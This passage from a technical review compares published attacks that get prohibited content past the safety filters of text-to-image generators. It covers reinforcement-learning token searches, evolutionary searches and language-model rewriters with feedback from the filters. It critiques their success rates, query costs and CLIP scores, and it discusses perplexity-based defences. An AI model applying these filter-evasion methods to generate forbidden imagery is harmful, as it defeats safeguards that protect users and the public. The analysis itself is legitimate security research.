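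The pictures' average CLIP scores ranged from 0.267 to 0.291, depending on the filter. Pictures from the unaltered target prompts, generated with the filter off, averaged 0.298. The search aimed for a passing score of 0.26, which kept the averages from falling much lower and so limited how large the difference could be. The lowest average, 0.267 for the text classifier, was about four-fifths of the way down from 0.298 to 0.26.

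For the keyword list, nearly untrained guesses must often have reached 0.26, because after only two queries the network has had almost no feedback to learn from. One likely reason is that most of the prompt was unchanged and still described the rest of the scene. In a prompt about a cat on a red sofa, for example, the words "on a red sofa" would still contribute to the score whatever replaced "cat".

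Yang and colleagues also varied the search and found a trade-off between using fewer queries and preserving meaning. Raising the pass mark from 0.22 to 0.30 brought the pictures closer to those from the target prompts, as measured by FID (lower is closer), but required more queries. Replacing the picture-based reward with a comparison of text embeddings cut the average from 9.5 queries to 2.2 but raised FID from 108 to 149. However, using an exact copy of the target's encoder, instead of a similar public one, improved FID from 108 to 97 and left the number of queries almost unchanged, at least for this filter.

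### SneakyPrompt against simpler searches

The same team compared reinforcement learning with three simpler ways of choosing tokens. A greedy search fixes the best token in one position before moving to the next. A beam search works in the same order but keeps several partial choices at each step. The brute-force search gives every token the same chance. All four worked against the filter that ships with Stable Diffusion:

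| Search | Average queries | Success rate | Success rate on re-use | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 9.5 | 100% | 69.4% | 108 |
| Greedy | 189 | 78.2% | 37.1% | 138 |
| Beam | 405 | 87.4% | 46.3% | 133 |
| Brute force | 1,094 | 100% | 61.4% | 128 |

Reinforcement learning used 20 times fewer queries than the greedy search and 115 times fewer than brute force, and its pictures resembled the target set most closely. The greedy search used fewer queries than the beam search but failed more often. If the average query counts include failed searches, dividing them by the success rate gives 242 queries per success for the greedy search and 464 for the beam search, which narrows the gap only slightly.

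Yang and colleagues describe the brute-force search as trying every combination, but it averaged only 1,094 queries when there were trillions of combinations. It probably drew random candidates until one passed the filter and reached the CLIP threshold. If so, about one candidate in a thousand did both, which fits the earlier evidence from prompt recovery that usable prompts are fairly common.

It is less clear how much of the reduction in queries came from reinforcement learning itself. A search that takes fewer than ten queries updates the network fewer than ten times, which is very little training. Yang and colleagues credit both the learning and their early-stopping rules, but they didn't give the simpler searches the same rules. A random search with the same stopping rules and the same choice of words to replace would have separated the two effects.

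The comparison also included three older methods for fooling text classifiers. They needed 28 to 43 queries, far fewer than brute force, and passed the filter at least 93% of the time. But their FIDs were between 149 and 166, worse than any of the other searches. These methods don't check the generated image, so they can stop at a prompt that has lost some of the meaning. Reinforcement learning used about 65% fewer queries than the one that needed the fewest, rather than the 50% fewer stated in the paper.

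These results are now mainly of historical interest because the generator dates from 2022 and the filters were small classifiers or keyword lists that the team ran separately. The results are still useful for comparing searches under identical conditions, which later papers rarely do as directly.

### Evolutionary search

In *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their program, TCBS-Attack, on a system with both a text filter and an image filter. The program starts with several altered copies of the target prompt. In each round it replaces some tokens with similar ones, compares the results and keeps the better candidates. Candidates that a filter narrowly rejected can be changed again, because a small edit may get them through.

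The objective compares the picture from the candidate prompt with the picture that an unfiltered copy of Stable Diffusion makes from the target prompt. The program searches for a prompt that passes both filters and makes the two pictures' CLIP image embeddings similar. When it chooses between two candidates, it compares their filter results first and uses similarity only to break ties. A picture that matches the target but is blocked by the image filter therefore always loses to a poor match that passes.

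Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but their program uses more information than a commercial service would normally return. It needs the amount by which a picture exceeded the image filter's threshold, and it needs the blocked pictures themselves to measure their similarity. The team had both in the main experiment because they ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its public filter.

The program averaged 532 queries per search. Its design requires at least 500 and allows at most 1,000, so the average mainly reflects the fixed number of rounds. SneakyPrompt averaged 9.5 queries, but its search can stop at the first acceptable picture, so comparing the two averages is a poor way to judge which method finds a good prompt sooner.

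The success rate on 200 target prompts depended heavily on the text filter and the content detector. These are the results when one success in four images was enough:

| Text filter | Success according to Q16 | Success according to MHSC |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to find unsafe prompts | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| Detoxify, a general detector of toxic language | 52.5% | 31.0% |

At 532 queries per search, these rates work out to about 1,000 to 3,000 queries per success, not counting the images generated for the final test. Changing only the detector changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.7.

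Liu and colleagues also gave three methods the same budget of 100 queries on 30 target prompts. Measured with the Q16 detector, TCBS-Attack succeeded on 18 prompts (60.0%), HTS-Attack, another evolutionary method, on 17 (56.6%), and SneakyPrompt on 11 (36.7%). The first two therefore differed by only one prompt. With MHSC, the second detector, the gap between them was larger, at 18 to 14. The team tested a modified version of HTS-Attack, with one filtering step changed to shorten its running time.

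When the researchers removed the text filter's feedback from the search, the share of prompts that passed that filter fell from 45.0% to 24.5%. Removing the image filter's feedback lowered the share of images that passed that filter only from 82.0% to 80.0%. The text filter's feedback apparently helped the search much more. The image filter may have been easy to pass with prompts of this kind, since SneakyPrompt's images passed it 81.5% of the time.

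The paper reports no semantic consistency score for the finished pictures, although the program calculates one for every candidate. The paper's success rates depend on content detectors, which don't check whether a picture matches the rest of the target prompt. Liu and colleagues' claim that the method preserves meaning is therefore based on the objective and a few example pictures.

### The JANUS comparison

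Zheng and colleagues report success rates, CLIP scores and running times in a single comparison, which the earlier papers do not. They took 200 target prompts written by users of Civitai, an image-sharing site, and made ten adversarial versions of each. They ran these on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, protected by a text classifier and an image filter. They counted an adversarial prompt as successful if at least one of up to eight images passed the filter and a separate detector found prohibited content in it.

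JANUS draws its prompts from the mixture of two distributions described earlier and adjusts the mixture according to the target system's responses. Besides MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt, it was compared with MMP, another optimisation-based search; QFA, which masks the target prompt's sensitive words; and PGJ, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. The product in the table is the share of prompts that passed the text filter multiplied by the share of those that then succeeded.

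| Method | CLIP score | Time | Passed text filter | Succeeded after passing | Product | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 0.37 | 88 s | 94.25% | 46.65% | 44.0% | 43.15% |
| QFA | 0.31 | 82 s | 37.00% | 28.65% | 10.6% | 25.30% |
| PGJ | 0.23 | 54 s | 32.75% | 41.21% | 13.5% | 17.15% |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.32 | 82 s | 34.00% | 31.00% | 10.5% | 11.24% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.25 | 1,551 s | 7.65% | 15.15% | 1.2% | 4.00% |
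| MMP | 0.00 | 1,098 s | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

At face value, JANUS kept the most meaning and succeeded most often. Among the methods with any success, CLIP scores ranged from 0.23 for PGJ to 0.37 for JANUS. JANUS took about as long as SneakyPrompt, and MMA-Diffusion took 18 times as long as JANUS.

### Success rates that don't multiply

Zheng and colleagues define the success rate as the product of the two shares in the table. If 37% of QFA's prompts passed the text filter and 28.65% of those succeeded, then 10.6% of all its prompts succeeded, but the paper reports 25.30%. Correlation between the filters can't explain the difference, because the second share already counts only prompts that passed the first filter. Yang, Gao and colleagues calculated the same kind of product correctly in their own tests. In one set of prompts, 22% passed a filter and 18% of those succeeded, and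 they reported 3.96% overall.

The main claim is that JANUS raised the best success rate from 25.30% to 43.15%, a factor of 1.7. If the two shares are correct, the best rival was PGJ at 13.5%, and JANUS did more than three times as well. The error therefore seems to understate JANUS's lead. It also makes the rivals' order uncertain, because QFA ranks first among them by the reported rates, but by the products of the two shares it ranks second, behind PGJ and just ahead of SneakyPrompt.

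JANUS's own figures are closer but still don't agree. With eight images, the product is 44.0%, the main table gives 43.15%, and a second table gives 44.50% for the same method on the same generator. With one image, the product is 16.3% and the reported rate is 12.40%. JANUS may have combined figures from separate runs, which could differ like this because image generation is random.

Another figure looks wrong at first but has an ordinary explanation. If every image had an independent 12.40% chance of success, eight images would give

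1 − (1 − 0.124)⁸ ≈ 65%

instead of the reported 43.15%. But that formula gives every prompt the same chance. The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used for language models lets the chances vary. Fitted to JANUS's reported rates for one image (12.40%) and four images (30.80%), it predicts about 42% for eight, very close to the reported figure. The shortfall is therefore what one would expect when prompts differ in quality.

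### Running times and CLIP scores

Zheng and colleagues describe the times as averages "per successful jailbreak" on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. MMP had no successes on that generator, so its 1,098 seconds can't be an average per success. That figure must be the time per search or come from another experiment, and the same may be true of the other times.

Which method looks most efficient depends on whether the reported times are per success or per search. If they really are per success, PGJ is the fastest and JANUS is slightly slower than SneakyPrompt. If they are per search, dividing them by the reported success rates gives about 203 seconds per success for JANUS, 317 for PGJ, 324 for QFA, 732 for SneakyPrompt and nearly 11 hours for MMA-Diffusion. Either way, MMA-Diffusion was by far the slowest of the methods that succeeded at all.

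Zheng and colleagues report no query counts or memory measurements. They say that older optimisation methods need thousands of queries, but MMA-Diffusion runs its many evaluations on the surrogate encoder and sends nothing to the target while searching. It could therefore be slow against a commercial generator but need few paid queries. They also claim that JANUS needs less memory than SneakyPrompt because SneakyPrompt relies on a large language model. In its original paper, however, SneakyPrompt uses a small LSTM, an older type of neural network.

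The CLIP scores are hard to interpret without the target prompts' scores when no filter is present. JANUS's 0.37 is well above the 0.298 that Yang and colleagues measured for pictures from unaltered target prompts, so Zheng and colleagues may have used a different encoder or scale. MMP's score of 0.00 suggests that the averages cover only images that got past the filter. If so, JANUS's average covers hundreds of successful prompts, while MMA-Diffusion's covers about 80 of the 2,000. The difference between the two averages may then partly reflect which target prompts each method succeeded on.

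Zheng and colleagues also tested the methods on SDXL. There the CLIP scores were higher for every method that succeeded, and the order changed:

| Method | CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP score on SDXL | Reported success rate on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 0.37 | 0.47 | 58.20% |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.32 | 0.38 | 18.49% |
| QFA | 0.31 | 0.41 | 24.26% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.43 | 4.85% |
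| PGJ | 0.23 | 0.39 | 19.95% |

From one generator to the other, MMA-Diffusion rose from fourth place to second, while SneakyPrompt fell from second to last. Only JANUS, in first place, and QFA, in third, ranked the same on both. Each method passed the text filter at exactly the same rate with both generators, which suggests that the researchers searched for prompts once and used them on both. If so, the change in ranking came from the generator.

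The success rates may not hold under other conditions either. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, MMA-Diffusion did far better than SneakyPrompt on SDXL. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse, though with different target prompts and filters.

Zheng and colleagues tested the design of JANUS by replacing its two distributions with one. Slightly more prompts passed the text filter (97.00% instead of 94.25%), but the overall success rate fell from 44.50% to 26.87%. They also fixed the mixture at various settings. More weight on the clean prompt helped candidates pass the filters but produced less prohibited content, while full weight on the target prompt led the text filter to block many more candidates. Letting the program adjust the mixture worked better than any fixed setting. They report no CLIP scores for these tests, so the results support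 the design as a way to balance filter evasion against prohibited content, but not the separate claim that the mixture keeps the target's meaning by construction.

### Why nonsense tokens raise perplexity

The objectives in these experiments reward a prompt for its effect on an encoder or a generator, not for being readable, so fragments that make no sense together can score as well as a sentence. A language model gives such fragments very low probabilities because they rarely follow one another in ordinary writing. An odd fragment can also make the next word harder to predict.

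Perplexity is sensitive to a few very improbable tokens. Suppose that a language model gives each token in a ten-token prompt a probability of 1/10, for a perplexity of 10. A search then replaces two of them with tokens that each have a probability of one in a million. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity becomes

10^((8 × 1 + 2 × 6) / 10) = 10² = 100

In a prompt of 40 tokens, the same two replacements raise it only from 10 to about 18. A filter that averages over the whole prompt can therefore miss a short piece of nonsense in a long description. Checking short stretches separately makes the nonsense easier to find.

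The search methods differ in how much nonsense they produce. MMA-Diffusion builds the entire prompt from random tokens, and *Mirage* (2026) lists high perplexity as a property of its text attack. SneakyPrompt replaces only a few words and leaves the rest readable. Its replacements can still be invented words, so Yang and colleagues suggested blocking words that appear in no dictionary. They considered this defence effective against some older attacks but knew of no image generator that used it in 2023. They also proposed checking each token's embedding separately, so that harmless words could not hide a sensitive one.

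None of the four papers tests a perplexity filter as a defence, so there is little direct evidence of how well one would work on an image generator. Trained text classifiers already stop many of the stranger prompts. Only 5.5% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts passed the stricter text filter in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and 7.65% passed the text filter in Zheng and colleagues'. Neither classifier measures perplexity. They may instead have flagged fragments that resemble sensitive words, or text unlike anything in their training data.

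A perplexity filter flags unusual wording, whether or not the request is prohibited. It would let through a plainly written request for a forbidden cat and might block a harmless prompt that contains misspellings, rare names or a string of disconnected style words. False alarms matter because most users are not attacking the system. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of ordinary prompts. Then only about one flagged prompt in 22 is adversarial. It is therefore more useful to check high-perplexity prompts more closely than to refuse them outright.

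Designers of search programs can respond by making fluency part of the objective, for example

maximise f(M(p), pₜ) − λ · log perplexity(p)

where λ sets how much fluency counts. They can also restrict replacements to real words or to words similar to the originals. TCBS-Attack chooses from similar tokens, and Liu and colleagues describe its prompts as natural, but they report no perplexity figures. A similar word can still be wrong for its sentence.

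These restrictions reduce the number of prompts available to the search, and some of the excluded prompts would have kept more of the target's meaning. Requiring fluent text may therefore lead to more attempts or to a prompt further from that meaning. Generating whole sentences with a language model avoids much of this difficulty because the candidates are already fluent and don't need to be repaired token by token.

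## Experiments with language models that rewrite prompts

Producing fluent rewrites takes computation for every call to the language model, and most programs still query the image generator to test whether a rewrite works.

JailFuzzer (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024, *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*) and OptJail (Chen and colleagues) run a new feedback loop for each target prompt. PromptTune (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*) instead trains a language model once, then rewrites new target prompts without querying the generator. ICER (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*) stores successful rewrites and shows some of them to the language model as examples.

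### What feedback adds

All four programs give a language model the target prompt and ask for a new version. A program with a feedback loop then tests that version. The test can show whether a filter refused the prompt, how similar the picture is to the target, and whether a content classifier found the forbidden element. The program adds some of these results to the language model's input for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change during the search.

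Chen and colleagues measured what each kind of feedback contributes. They used a small language model to rewrite 200 target prompts for FLUX.1-schnell, an open image generator. The text filter, ShieldLM, was also a language model and gave a reason for each refusal. They allowed up to 50 attempts per target.

| What the rewriter had to go on | Passed the text filter | CLIP score | Reported attempts per success | Estimate including failed searches |
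|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target prompt, one attempt | 29.5% | 0.2579 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, with repeated attempts | 47.0% | 0.2457 | 22.4 | 79 |
| Also the filter's response | 91.5% | 0.2557 | 14.5 | 19 |
| Also the CLIP score | 88.0% | 0.2760 | 11.3 | 18 |
| Also earlier failed attempts | 99.0% | 0.2762 | 8.5 | 9 |

The reported averages must leave out failed searches, because the first row gives 1.0 attempt per success although 70% of the attempts failed. The last column includes them, assuming that each failed search with repeated attempts used all 50. On that assumption, feedback cut the attempts per success from about 79 to 9. Trying each target once took only 3.4 attempts per success, but it solved only the easiest 29.5% of targets.

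The filter's response accounts for most of the rise in the bypass rate, and the CLIP score accounts for most of the gain in similarity. The filter's response is the feedback a searcher is least likely to get from a real service, which may refuse a request without saying why. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without that feedback, the program has to rewrite prompts generically.

### The costs compared

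| | JailFuzzer | OptJail | PromptTune | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | 4.6 on average for most filters, 12.6 for a stricter one | 8.5 per success | None to write a prompt, one to use it | Up to 30 candidate prompts per target |
| Time | Not among the headline results | Shortest in the team's own comparison | 3.6 seconds per prompt, for the untrained version | 6 to 8 minutes per target |
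| Training or other fixed cost | No training, but a pool of starting prompts | Preliminary runs for the part aimed at image filters | About 132,000 trial prompts | No training, but an early period with few stored successes |
| Helper-model calls | Several in each round, to check the picture and to write and rank variants | One rewrite per attempt, and a CLIP comparison for each picture | One rewrite per target | Five rewrites per iteration, plus similarity and content checks |

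JailFuzzer needs few queries partly because it uses helper models. One agent, a language or vision-language model with memory and tools, evaluates the returned picture and writes several variants of the prompt. A second agent ranks the variants by how likely they are to pass the filter and keep the target's meaning, and the program sends only the highest-ranked ones. This saves queries by moving work to the searcher's own machine. According to Chin and colleagues, JailFuzzer needs at least two high-end GPUs to hold its models.

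OptJail's reported average of 8.5 attempts also appears to exclude the pictures generated in its second search. The full program runs this search after finding a prompt that passes the text filter, and aims it at the image filter. It raised the share of pictures that passed the image filter from 59.0% to 75.5%, yet the reported average is 8.5 with or without it.

The number of attempts also varies widely between targets. OptJail succeeded on 63% of targets within five attempts, 78% within ten and 99% within 50. A prompt that works against one filter often works against others without a new search. The prompts that OptJail found using ShieldLM passed a filter based on GPT-4.1 97.0% of the time and one based on DeepSeek-V3 83.5%.

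*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* describes another feedback loop, in which a rewriter of 7 or 8 billion parameters gets feedback from a much larger judge, of 235 billion. Replacing the judge's detailed feedback with pass-or-fail signals raised the average number of queries from 14.3 to 23.4. The detailed feedback therefore saved about nine queries on average, but the method made many calls to the judge.

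### Training once

PromptTune, which Jiang and colleagues call query-free, queries the protected generator during training but not afterwards. They started with 66,000 target prompts and had an open language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write two versions of each. They tried the versions on the protected generator and scored each resulting picture with CLIP. If at least one version scored above 0.26, the better one became the preferred answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which made it more likely to write prompts like the preferred answer than like the other one.

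Training PromptTune took 132,000 queries, one for each of two versions of 66,000 prompts. These would cost about $5,300 to $46,000 at the typical price of an Images 2.0 picture. The team avoided such fees by using a public generator, SDXL-Turbo. In one of the team's tests, SneakyPrompt averaged 6.55 queries per target, compared with one for PromptTune. The team tested PromptTune on 300 targets, but at that rate, and with equal success rates, it would need almost 24,000 to make up for the queries used in training.

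Training raised the share of prompts that passed a text classifier from 23–29% to 70–83%, depending on the set of target prompts. The reported 3.6 seconds per prompt should be about right for the trained model too, since both versions write a prompt in one call. MMA-Diffusion took 1,329 seconds (about 22 minutes) per prompt on the same hardware. Chin and colleagues measured 12 to 15 minutes for it, and Zheng and colleagues about 26.

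SneakyPrompt can also start its search from a PromptTune prompt instead of the target prompt. This reduced the number of queries in 14 of 15 tests and lowered the average across the tests from 7.5 to 2.8, not counting training. As measured by FID, the images became less like the reference set in eight tests and more like it in seven. In the worst case, FID rose from 128 to 222.

Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if they had been independent. In one test, the trained model passed the text classifier 71% of the time with one attempt and 83% with two, compared with the 92% expected from two independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues report these results for their set of short prompts, but elsewhere they report single-attempt rates of 83% for that set and 71% for a different set, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

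### Re-using past successes

ICER gives a language model, with no additional training, three stored examples, each pairing an earlier target prompt with its rewrite. The program scores each stored example with a Beta distribution, raising the parameter α after a good result and β after a poor one. Before each rewrite, it chooses examples by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a random number from every example's distribution and picks the three highest. Examples that have worked well are usually picked more often, but those with a short record can still be picked.

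Chin and colleagues tested ICER on six versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified to suppress unwanted content. They chose 466 target prompts about nudity that failed on all six. The search ran for 2,000 iterations with five candidate prompts in each. The paper reports how many iterations a successful search took, and the table converts this number to candidates. The last column instead divides all 10,000 candidates by the number of successes.

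| Modified generator | Attack success rate | Candidates per success, ignoring failures | All candidates per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX | 57.4% | 15 | 37 |
| ESD | 48.7% | 12 | 44 |
| SAFREE | 39.9% | 7 | 54 |
| Receler | 36.3% | 11 | 59 |
| RECE | 29.6% | 9 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.6% | 9 | 122 |

Ignoring failures makes AdvUnlearn, the hardest generator to attack, look easier than SLD-MAX, the easiest, because ICER solved only a few easy targets on AdvUnlearn and those took few attempts. Counting every candidate reverses this ranking. Each candidate that passed the similarity check also needed three images for the final test, so the number of images could be even higher.

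ICER's stored examples clearly help, but less than one of the paper's comparisons suggests. On ESD, ICER's success rate was 48.7%, against 15.2% for the same language model with three fixed examples. The lower figure appears to come from a single pass through the targets, while ICER ran for all 2,000 iterations. After one pass each, the rates were 24.3% and 15.2%. The fixed examples did better for about the first 140 iterations, because ICER had not yet collected many successes.

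How closely a new target resembles ICER's stored examples does not explain which targets it solves. Chin and colleagues report that, on ESD, the average similarity to the stored examples was 0.375 for successes and 0.374 for failures, a difference too small to account for ICER's results.

Other results fit this conclusion. Choosing stored examples at random succeeded 43.4% of the time on ESD, not far below the 48.7% for Thompson sampling. When another language model sorted the successful rewrites by approach, it found seven approaches in ICER's prompts but only two when ICER used fixed examples. The examples, whatever their subject, may therefore help by suggesting a wider range of approaches. However, the classification came from one model and doesn't show that variety caused the success.

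Memory contributed less in the defence-profiling paper, where removing the store of past successes lowered the success rate on SDXL from 97.9% to 91.6% and raised the average number of queries only from 14.3 to 15.4. JailFuzzer also draws on earlier successes and failures, although Chin and colleagues list it among the methods that treat each target separately. Many programs combine several of these ways of distributing the search effort.

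### Does a CLIP gap of 0.0125 matter?

Chen and colleagues report that OptJail bypassed the ShieldLM filter 99.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for SneakyPrompt. With that filter, OptJail's CLIP score was 0.2762 and SneakyPrompt's was 0.2625, a gap of 0.0137. Chen and colleagues instead compare OptJail's score with 0.2637, which is SneakyPrompt's score with a different filter, Detoxify, and reduces the gap to 0.0125.

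The paper's main comparison gives OptJail a score of 0.2762 and a 75.5% bypass rate on the image filter, but its test of OptJail's components reports these figures for different versions. The version with the 75.5% bypass rate scored 0.2715, and the version that scored 0.2762 bypassed the filter only 59.0% of the time. Using 0.2715 would reduce the matched gap to 0.0090.

The paper gives no error bars for these averages, but its human study allows a rough estimate. Of 200 pictures, 48 had CLIP scores below 0.23, 63 were between 0.23 and 0.26, and 89 were above 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.036. The chance of a gap of 0.0137 then depends on how many pictures each average covers:

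- With 200 pictures for each method, the standard error of the gap (how much it would typically vary by chance) is about 0.0036. The gap is almost four times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
- If SneakyPrompt's average covers only the 18 or so prompts that passed ShieldLM, the standard error is about 0.009. The gap is then only 1.6 times as large, which could easily be chance.

Even if the gap between the CLIP scores of 0.2637 and 0.2762 isn't due to chance, it could be too small for people to notice. In the same study, four annotators rated each picture as not aligned, partly aligned or fully aligned with the target prompt. Their ratings matched the three CLIP ranges for 164 of the 200 pictures (Cohen's kappa of about 0.72), which supports CLIP as a coarse measure in this setting. But both scores are in the top range, where the annotators rated 78 of 89 pictures fully aligned,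 so the study doesn't test whether people can see a difference between them.

The gap of 0.0125 is about a fifth of the difference between the average score for pictures from the unaltered target prompts (0.288) and the average for pictures from MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which are made of random-looking tokens (0.2285 with ShieldLM). It is also close to the drop of 0.009 that a wrong detail caused in the validation study with altered captions. PGJ, another method that rewrites prompts with a language model, scored 0.2792, higher than OptJail, but only 20.5% of its prompts passed ShieldLM.

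The scores suggest that OptJail passed a strict text filter far more often than SneakyPrompt without a large loss of similarity. They don't establish that OptJail's pictures kept more of the target's meaning. To test that, people would have to compare the two methods' pictures for the same targets without knowing which method made each one.

### Consistency in the other experiments

The trained PromptTune model had lower CLIP similarity scores than SneakyPrompt in all six comparisons, ranging from 0.219 to 0.263 against 0.268 to 0.285. PromptTune had one attempt per target, while SneakyPrompt could keep searching for a better picture. Jiang and colleagues report CLIP scores only for MACE and SafeGen, two generators with erased concepts. For ordinary filters, they report bypass rates and FID, neither of which measures whether an individual picture matches its target.

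ICER instead compares two pictures. It requires a similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the picture from the rewritten prompt and the picture from the original one. To choose this threshold, Chin and colleagues had 98 people rate pairs of harmless pictures from 1 (dissimilar) to 3 (highly similar):

| Required similarity | Average human rating | Attack success rate on ESD |
|---|---|---|
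| 0.9 | 2.85 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 2.87 | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.72 | 49.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 59.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 67.4% |

Human ratings fall sharply below the 0.7 threshold, which supports that choice. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut the success rate to less than a third and barely change the human rating.

Another problem is that ICER takes its reference picture from the modified generator, which has already suppressed the forbidden element. If the erased concept were "cat", the reference would show a red sofa in a sunny room without a cat. A new picture could resemble it closely and still have no cat, so ICER uses a content classifier to check for the forbidden element. Neither check tests whether the cat is asleep.

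The team had GPT-4o compare 100 of ICER's successful pictures with the original prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pictures averaged 3.94 for keeping the main object or scene and 4.37 for showing what the prompt specifically asked for. These scores are better evidence of consistency with the prompt than similarity to the suppressed picture is, but they cover only successes and come from a single model.

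### How fluent prompts drift

Unlike a token search, which can lose the intended meaning by adding nonsense, a fluent rewrite can lose it while still reading like a sensible description. The rewrite may soften the request, obscure it with detail, or become too long for the encoder.

A rewriter may get a prompt past a filter by softening its meaning. For example, changing "cat" to "pet" may get past a filter against cats but produce a picture of a dog. OptJail's results show a trade-off between passing the filter and keeping the meaning. With only the filter's response as feedback, 91.5% of the prompts passed and the CLIP score, which measures similarity, was 0.2557. Adding the CLIP score as feedback raised it to 0.2760 and lowered the bypass rate to 88.0%. Some of the earlier prompts had apparently passed because they described less of the target content. In 20 searches that Chen and colleagues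 followed step by step, the text's similarity to the target fell at first, as the filter became more likely to accept the prompt, and recovered in later steps.

PromptTune's training shows a similar trade-off. Raising the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, increased the bypass rate from 51–69% to 92–93%. FID also rose, from 157–183 to 195–251, even though more pictures were available, which would normally lower it. The results were less clear when Jiang and colleagues removed the CLIP requirement from the training data. The bypass rate rose from 70–83% to 83–97%, but any softening of the prompts didn't show up in FID, which stayed about the same or improved.

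A rewrite can dilute a prompt for a picture of a cat by adding a bookcase, a patterned rug and a view of the garden, until the cat is a small detail in the background. OptJail's prompts were 34% longer than the originals on average and shared only 23% of their words with them. Neither figure proves that the pictures lost anything, since a different description can produce the same scene. The CLIP score is also a poor guide because it can drop when a picture has extra scenery, even if nothing is missing.

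The defence-profiling paper says that wordy prompts may dilute the meaning, but its results don't demonstrate this. Its example of a wordy rewriter is DACA, which describes a scene in separate parts. DACA's successful pictures had an average CLIP score of 0.329, the second highest of all the methods, but its success rate was only 7.5%, so the average may cover mostly easy targets.

In ICER's experiments, Chin and colleagues asked the language model either to extend the target prompt or to rewrite it at a similar length. With stored examples and one pass through the targets, the similar-length prompts succeeded more often on four of the six generators, by up to ten percentage points. The longer prompts did better on the other two, by less than one point. Success required similarity to the reference picture, so these results are consistent with the added text diluting the target prompt, but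 the team didn't measure how much detail each picture lost.

CLIP's limit of 77 tokens leaves 75 for the prompt. If a 60-token prompt grows by 34%, it has about 80 tokens, and the encoder discards the last five, so a colour or object named there can't affect the picture. Chin and colleagues say that ICER's prompts are notably longer than its rivals' and that Stable Diffusion cuts off anything past the limit. They argue that the comparison is still fair because every method faces the same limit. That is reasonable for comparing success rates, but a person who reads the whole prompt may think it preserves details that the generator never received. The evidence that truncation causes drift is indirect, because its effect on these pictures is uncertain.

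### Baselines, filters and judges

Each team chose the methods, filters and judges for its own comparison, and these choices can affect the scores more than the differences between methods do. MMA-Diffusion had a CLIP score of 0.2285 in Chen and colleagues' test with ShieldLM, close to the lowest in the comparison, but 0.3345 in the defence-profiling paper, the highest there. The difference of 0.106 is more than eight times the gap Chen and colleagues report between OptJail and SneakyPrompt. Both teams used the same version of CLIP, but they used different generators and target prompts, and the defence-profiling team averaged only over successful pictures.

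Bypass rates vary as much. Three teams tested MMA-Diffusion against what appears to be the same public list of forbidden words. Jiang and colleagues found that 27% to 59% of its prompts passed, depending on the targets, while Chen and colleagues found that 85% did. The defence-profiling paper reports an attack success rate of 97%, but that measure also requires a detector to find prohibited content in the picture.

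A competing method can also score poorly because of how a team ran it. JailFuzzer got past most conventional filters almost every time in Dong and colleagues' own experiments, but averaged a 21% success rate in the defence-profiling paper, which used a stricter test and included harder safeguards. Chen and colleagues say they ran JailFuzzer separately against each of six text filters, yet they report the same CLIP score, 0.2701, for five of them. Separate searches would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places. Chen and colleagues' results for DACA appear to rest on as few as 24 prompts.

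OptJail's main result also depends on the choice of filter. Its prompts passed ShieldLM 99.0% of the time but passed a small text classifier only 31.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the classifier, which wrongly flagged 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions and would therefore be impractical for a real service. But the trained PromptTune model passed the same classifier 70% to 83% of the time on other target prompts, so the classifier's strictness may not fully explain OptJail's low rate.

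When a picture passes a filter, the judge has to check whether it still shows the forbidden element or whether the rewritten prompt softened the request. OptJail's main results include a CLIP score and the share of prompts and pictures that passed each filter, but no separate test for the forbidden element. Its 99.0% is therefore a bypass rate, and its attack success rate could be considerably lower.

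OptJail and PromptTune also use CLIP both to select prompts and to assess the results, so their scores may partly reflect CLIP's errors. ICER checks similarity during its search, whereas the researchers checked most rival methods' prompts only afterwards. They tried adding a similarity requirement to three of those methods and found no consistent improvement. This test makes the comparison fairer, though they may not have found the best way to adapt each method.

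The rewriting methods can't be ranked against one another from these experiments. Chen and colleagues compared OptJail with seven earlier attacks, including JailFuzzer, but not with PromptTune or ICER. The PromptTune and ICER teams each left out the other three methods. Most of the target prompts also concern sexual content, so even a fair ranking on them might not hold for other prohibited subjects.

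## Independent reproductions and tests on commercial systems

Ranking attacks fairly requires testing them all with the same target prompts, filters and judge. Sheng and colleagues attempted this in June 2026 with PixJail, which some indexes list as CIPHER. They rebuilt eleven published attacks and ran them first under each paper's own conditions, then under the same conditions for all.

### Rebuilding eleven attacks

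PixJail uses language models to turn a paper into a working program. One model reads the paper and any original code, then writes a specification. A second writes the attack, and a third checks it against the specification and returns it with corrections. The system builds the evaluation code in a similar way, and people then check it. Building a program took 13 minutes on average, which doesn't measure how long the attack takes to run.

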